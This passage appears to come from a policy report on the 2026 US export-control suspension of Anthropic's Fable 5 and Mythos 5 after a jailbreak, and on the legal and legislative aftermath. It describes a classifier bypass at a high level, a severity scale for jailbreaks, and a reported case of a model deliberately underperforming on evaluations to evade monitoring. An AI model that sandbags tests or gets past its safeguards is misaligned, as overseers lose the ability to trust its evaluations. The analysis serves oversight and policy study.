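The administration has not publicly explained why it kept the framework private, and it did not answer Semafor's request for a reason. There is a reasonable case for classifying the test itself, because a realistic cyber test may contain working attacks or unpatched flaws, and publishing it would make them available to criminals.

Publishing the questions would also encourage developers to train for the test. A company hoping to sell security products could raise its model's score without making it better at other work. A company that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping its other abilities. Keeping the questions secret makes both harder but does not fully solve the problem. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected.

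None of this justifies keeping the whole framework secret. OpenAI publicly describes what a model must be able to do to reach its "Critical" level, and Britain's AI Security Institute explained how it tested Mythos Preview without giving away an attack. The government could publish a general description of the threshold, the time limit, the rules for handling models and the criteria for trusted partners, because none of these would help someone break into a network.

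Secrecy also makes planning harder. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. A company cannot work out in advance whether its next model will need that time. The order lets it ask the government, but in September Axios's sources still had no clear answer on how to do so. Semafor reported concern that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Many of these firms are probably too far behind the leaders to be covered, and those about to catch up have the most to lose.

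Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Researchers outside the government therefore have no results they can use to check whether the NSA's test misses a dangerous skill or sets the threshold so low that harmless models wait a month.

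Outside assessors with security clearances could check the classified test for errors without revealing its contents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting the results of AI systems on "institutional faith" alone. The Federation also criticises the order for letting the same officials set the standard and decide who meets it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, private organisations that work mainly for the government, as outside assessors. Their staff can hold clearances, but the centres would not be fully independent of the agencies that pay them.

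## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews. It also gave a small group of Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's strict safeguards on hacking. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Mythos 5 also lacked Fable's strict safeguards on biology. Anthropic had withdrawn both models by Friday night.

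Anthropic had expected people to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested the safeguards for thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that jailbreaks were still possible, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate them.

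Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Three days after the order, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear why Amazon had run the test or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want the model withdrawn.

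### A ban on foreigners that shut out everyone

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an is-informed letter, issued under export-control law. Lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could access either model. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

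Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick had cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name the users he feared without explaining what was wrong with the safeguards.

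The order did not forbid American citizens to use either model, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking the account holder would not have been enough, because employees from twenty countries may share an American company's account. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers within hours and left its other models running.

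### A grave bypass or a minor one

David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest statement of the government's case on X the next day. He said it was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so parts of it are second-hand. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards.

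Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyber weapon was serious by definition. Anthropic described the same finding as a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it argued that no developer could release anything new if officials recalled every model with a flaw like this.

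Only the government's side has claimed that Anthropic refused to act. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that officials had asked it to fix or withdraw the model before the order. If they asked and it refused, the order looks less abrupt, although the whole exchange would still have taken place within three days. A weaker claim, which Semafor attributed to an unnamed source, is that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. No evidence for the suspicion has appeared in public.

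Anthropic's account changed too. On 12 June the company mentioned only the discovery of known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who criticised the order in an open letter, wrote that the bypass was simple, but that Fable's output was defensive and the researchers had done further work by hand to turn it into scripts. The three descriptions may refer to different parts of Amazon's report.

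The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving what it called a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It considered a bypass minor if the user got responses only to requests within that margin. Sacks was more concerned that Fable and Mythos were the same model. On that view, someone who has found one way past the safeguards may find another that gets further, and officials cannot safely wait to see how much gets through.

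Anthropic was in a weak position to complain that officials were alarmed. Gizmodo's *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government* pointed out that the company had spent two months telling the public how dangerous such models were, and was now calling the flaws "relatively simple". This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it doesn't settle how serious the bypass was.

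### What Anthropic's tests can show

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It reported that many of these models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. They included Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models and five of Anthropic's own, among them Opus 4.6 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

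If these results are right, the order did not keep any of the help described in Amazon's report from the people Lutnick was worried about, because a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

But the tests covered only what Amazon had shown, and easy tasks hide differences between models. Opus 4.6 matched Fable 5 on the exploit demonstration, yet Mythos Preview had far outdone Opus 4.6 in April's Firefox tests. Someone would have to try the bypass on much harder programs to find out whether it exposed abilities of that kind. Anthropic says the bypass unlocked one borderline behaviour and no abilities unique to Mythos, but that is the company's own judgement and it has an interest in the answer.

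Anthropic still trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only this technique, so it is little guide to how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier probably did more to satisfy the government than to hinder attackers.

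Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate. Anthropic is the only public source for the researchers' verdict.

In July the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. Fable had its new classifier by then, so the result cannot show how strong the June version was.

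### Approval in two steps

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick sent a second letter saying that the talks had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff.

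Fable 5 remained restricted, so for four days nobody could buy it, even though some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main worry was who might use the model, because officials could name the organisations on a list but could not name every member of the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he announced on X that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (the risk that they would reach the wrong users). He did not explain what had changed. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing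 power for official tests.

The order met few of the conditions that would make an emergency power easy to check. It took effect at once, but it had no published trigger and no end date. The same person declared the danger and later decided that it had passed. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Such a review might have included officials from outside Commerce who had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

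### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure probably counts everyone with access, whether or not they used it, since the model had been on sale for only three days. Few customers had probably come to depend on it by then, so withdrawing it would have caused unusually little disruption.

Subscribers lost less. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its ordinary plans until 23 June and then charge separately for it, and the shutdown took up most of that period. When the model came back, the company included it for another week, but subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly usage limit on it.

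Anthropic's foreign staff could not work on the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that this might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He also thought a lasting control of this kind would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. The second letter lifted the staff restriction for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Anthropic was supposed to repair.

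The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Axios reported that the loss had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, and partners could still use Anthropic's weaker models. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones. On 30 June, the legal controls were gone, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the rest.

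Investors also had reason to worry. Techzine noted that Anthropic planned to list its shares soon, and that a lasting ban would have left it without revenue from a model that had probably cost billions of dollars to develop. The company therefore had a strong motive to settle quickly, whether or not it agreed with the order.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers the military considers unsafe to rely on. The company had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic sued.

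Because of this history, some saw the June order as another punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order and writing that it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology.

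Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

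The Pentagon and the Commerce Department wanted nearly opposite things from Anthropic. The Pentagon objected to the company being able to change how its models behaved. Commerce, according to Sacks, punished it for not changing a model quickly enough.

None of these rulings concerned the Commerce Department's letter. The California decision makes it more plausible that hostility within the government motivated the letter, but other facts are evidence against this. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and by 25 June White House officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Unlike OpenAI, however, Anthropic received an order backed by the threat of prosecution. There is no published standard for when a jailbreak justifies government action, so neither the companies nor the officials can show whether the treatment was fair.

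Anthropic had asked for the government to have such a power, and its complaint was about the order's lack of process. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that in early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The company had been working on the draft with Glasswing partners and had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its collaborators. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

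An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may then raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but nobody may lower it.

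If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The table applies the draft to Amazon's finding. The scores are the author's own reading, not an official rating.

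| Measure | What earns a high score | The June finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts | Zero if Anthropic's tests are right; at or near the top if Sacks is |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low: several vulnerabilities, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | Medium: a simple technique, but with some work by hand |
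| Discoverability | Already public, or almost as easy to find | High: simple, and in the press within three days |

The finding is CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, and the other three scores don't matter, but it would rate high on the scale on Sacks's account. The draft would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether the bypass let an expert do anything that other tools could not, which a laboratory could test. CAISI could have tried the technique on harder programs and compared the results with GPT-5.5's.

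Anthropic wrote the draft after a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same, and the rule about capability gain makes that defence a general principle. This is reasonable, since withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if one careless developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less serious under the rule. The draft also does not specify a level at which a government should step in. Anthropic made a commitment only for itself, promising to start work on a remedy as soon as it had confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

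Someone also has to score the severity of each jailbreak. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Drawing on experience there, Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the laboratories listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee to act. A shared scale would give both sides the same vocabulary, and the developer would still make the decision. CNAS (2026), a think tank, proposed on 26 June that the government create a standing process to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and match the response to it. If such a process had existed two weeks earlier, Amazon's report would have gone to people whose job was to test it.

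On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, had proposed a rating system for AI jailbreaks. It was modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The forum's criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment closely resemble three of the four in Anthropic's draft, though that does not prove that the forum adopted the draft. The system was still a proposal, and no government had tied an emergency power to it.

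## Whether giving access to a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department could act on Amazon's bypass only if a law gave it the power, however serious the bypass was. Export law applied only if hosted access, which was all Anthropic's customers had, counted as an export. A programmer in Toronto who asked Fable 5 a question received only text in reply. Outsiders could not judge whether that was an export until 16 June, when Bloomberg published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, according to Harvard Law Review.

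Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The requirement covered sending a model out of the United States or from one foreign country to another. It also covered releasing a model to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export and depends on the person's citizenship. The requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent another letter changing or cancelling it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

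### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, is meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Its general prohibition requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that an item is intended for such a service. A second paragraph lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

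Mayer Brown thought the models' reported skill at attacking software gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those services. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. It shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown said this regulation had never been used to impose a worldwide requirement that ignored the user's country and purpose. Commerce could answer that Anthropic had no way to tell a Chinese intelligence officer from any other customer, so an order limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade. That is a practical reason for a wide ban, but it is hard to describe a ban on all foreigners as a restriction on specific exports.

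The application procedure is also poorly suited to model access. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires anyone applying under section 744.22 to supply all known information about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would have had to apply under that section even to let a Canadian engineer in its own office work on Fable 5.

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), fits the breadth of the order better because it isn't limited to a list of hostile countries. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and requires the commerce secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The text on FindLaw expressly lets the secretary impose an interim control by telling a single company that it needs a licence, so Congress had foreseen something like Lutnick's letter.

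However, the same sentence limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President leads the identification in coordination with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and the process must include a period for public comment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that BIS stopped classifying each technology as "emerging" or "foundational" because doing so had sometimes delayed controls. But the technology must still be identified. Commerce could argue that an interim control is by nature imposed before the full process has finished. That reading would make sense for a dangerous model that had been on sale for three days, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "identified".

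Both powers also require an export or transfer of something that export law covers. Whether the order was legal therefore depended on what, if anything, Anthropic's foreign users and staff received.

### The weights and the answers

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, because anyone who has them has the model. If Anthropic sent a copy to a data centre in Canada, that would be an export in the ordinary sense. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology too. Rozenshtein also thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights.

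It is still arguable whether the deemed-export rule covers foreign employees' access to weights. The rule does not cover object code (compiled programs). Like object code, weights are numbers for a computer to use, and people can't read them as they read source code. If a court treated weights as object code, Anthropic would still need permission to send them abroad, but not to let a foreign employee in San Francisco handle them.

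Limiting the order to model weights would have given it the firmest legal basis, but it would not have affected Fable 5's customers, who never received the weights. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign staff, whom nobody had accused of anything, and it would have done nothing about the bypass that prompted the order.

Customers do receive a model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item they cover. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone build or use controlled hacking tools might therefore itself be controlled technology. For example, the rule on intrusion software does not cover the finished software, so Anthropic might need a licence for a model's explanation of how to build an attack, but not for the attack code alone. The rule's exemption for reporting flaws and responding to attacks would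 apply to much of what defenders want from a model.

This theory does not fit the letter Lutnick wrote. Harvard Law Review points out that he restricted the two models by name, not particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone develop. Most answers would help with none. (The definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant a chatbot.)

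The theory could still support a wider ban if Anthropic's filters were so weak that controlled answers were likely to reach foreign users. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban on such preventive grounds. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the bypass. The preventive argument is much stronger on David Sacks's account than on Anthropic's, under which there was little to prevent.

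### Using a model without receiving it

Lutnick's order mainly stopped hosted access, and BIS's past decisions weigh against treating that access as an export. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release either. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

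BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. BIS can change its interpretation, but it seems to have done so in a private letter while still publishing the opposite advice.

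Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Whoever does this acquires some of the first model's abilities without having its weights. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distil models this way. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), the fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos was partly a fear that an adversary could distil it, though that report rests on a single source.

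Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. Giving a foreign colleague object code does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can, slowly and with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, model access shouldn't count as a release just because someone might use it to copy the model's abilities through distillation. The comparison is a good one, but it may understate the government's case. Where a laboratory really has distilled a model, the access was more than "potential". Even then, distillation takes so many questions that it would justify limits on volume or checks on heavy users, but not treating one question from Toronto as an export.

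The exception for published software is another difficulty for Commerce. Section 734.7 exempts software that its owner has widely disseminated, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible claim to the exception. Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights, so the claim fails if the weights are the controlled item. But if Commerce treats using a model as receiving it, Fable 5 looks much more like published software, because Anthropic had offered it to the public. The exception would be harder to claim for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

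Lawyers disagreed about this from the start. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Loveless went further in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and found the government's case persuasive. She argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a cautious official stops the deemed export first and settles the technical merits later. But export-control experts told Reuters, in a report published in Dawn, that companies provide AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control.

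Loveless's approach is sensible if there is a deemed export to stop, but that was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. On the published text, Commerce had a reasonable case for restricting foreign employees who handled the weights, a weaker one for restricting certain answers, and a poor one for cutting off ordinary customers.

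### Sanctions and supply-chain powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It covers transactions and property as well as exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia under the act already extend to some cloud services. Hosted access would therefore fit more easily under IEEPA than under export law.

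However, the Berman Amendment, a limit Congress wrote into IEEPA, stops the President from regulating the export of "any information or informational materials", in the words of a federal court opinion published by FindLaw. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers are arguably protected. An essay that a customer asks for certainly looks like information, but working attack code looks more like a tool, and roughly that distinction divided the judges over Bernstein's encryption program. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it could not have acted in quite the same way.

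Another possibility was Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order was designed to keep risky foreign products out of American networks, but in June officials were worried about an American product reaching foreigners. Under the order, agencies also determine whether particular countries or persons are adversaries, and no such finding could cover every foreign national, including the citizens of American allies.

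Commerce also could not rely on the Treasury's broad view of cloud services, because the two departments act under different statutes. The Treasury's authority over a "transaction" does not determine what Commerce may call a "release".

### Why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act

Five months before Lutnick's letter, the House of Representatives voted to give Commerce power over remote access. Members were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips but could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, called this a "major loophole" and said that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. Bill Huizenga, a fellow Republican, argued that if China can't buy a technology, it shouldn't be able to rent it. Some members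 were also concerned about software. Michael Baumgartner, for example, listed access to tools for offensive cyber operations among the dangers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 Act. The bill defines this as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from a different location. The commerce secretary would also have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baumgartner told the House that the bill was about people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition covers any "foreign person", including Canadians.

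Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this authority. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. The bill's Democratic manager, Gabe Amo, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Still, the government would have to explain why the House had to create a power Commerce already held.

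If the bill became law, it would fill the largest gap in the legal basis for an order like Lutnick's, though Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction. The bill sets no time limit on a restriction and creates no right to a hearing. It would require the secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access. But an is-informed letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so Congress might learn of the letter only after it was sent.

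The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the tracking site The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and another tracker, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in August. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Who assessed the risk

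On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk, the technical tests and the names of those who had taken part. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. Finally, they asked what authority Commerce had relied on if it had skipped the interagency and public process for emerging technology.

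The members asked for a reply by 26 June. That day, Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that let approved organisations use Mythos 5. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* argued that the letter did little to answer the deeper questions about using export controls.

Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a fuller account to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global, Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done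 its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, the department's testing centre.

This makes CAISI's findings important, but the government has not published them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the repair. The researchers may still have warned that the remaining risk was too great, or they may have reached their view only after the order. Without a dated assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick followed his experts' advice, overruled them or acted before they had finished.

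Kessler also defended the lack of a formal interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. That may well be correct for the military-intelligence regulation. His defence is much weaker for the other power Lutnick cited, because the statute requires several departments to take part in identifying a technology before Commerce controls it.

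Hoefer also describes two tests the assessors could have applied. One is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and the other is simply whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's defence, that other models could find the same flaws, matters only under the first test. Hoefer thinks the second is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and it also lets them act before a capability spreads. But it could apply to nearly every frontier model. Commerce has not said which test it used.

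Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Mayer Brown suggested that once officials knew which technical features worried them, BIS could instead publish a control under classification 0Y521, a holding category, so that every developer could see what was covered. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but told the committee that more regulation did not mean more national security. For the time being, he pointed to the voluntary reviews. He said companies that did not take part now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

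### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It depended on Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend enforcement in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not later regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

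MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. Legion also claimed protection under the Berman Amendment. The procedural claim was probably the hardest to win, because Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary procedural rules. The claim that Commerce had no authority over hosted access at all looked stronger, and the government would have had to respond by explaining in public how a model is exported when it answers a question.

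The government never had to give that explanation to a judge. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once its access was back. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful, and a company that has regained access has little reason to keep suing.

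## Bills that would create emergency powers over models, July to October 2026

On 23 July 2026, about three weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would replace letters like Lutnick's with a power written for AI. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model for a limited time because of an imminent catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal law that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that news of Mythos's cyber abilities had led her to support the bill.

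The same week, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency power. In October, Politico published a third proposal, a confidential draft by Anthropic that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act in committee in September. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November.

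### What the commerce secretary would have to find

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count. The model must contribute by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

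The bill allows an emergency order only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, which it defines as "present or impending". Under this definition, it may be enough that the risk already exists, even if the harm is not about to happen. For example, if a model on sale today could help someone make a pathogen two years from now, the secretary could argue that the risk is already present. A broad definition makes sense because nobody can predict when a terrorist will use a model, but it makes "imminent" a much weaker limit on officials than the word's ordinary meaning would be.

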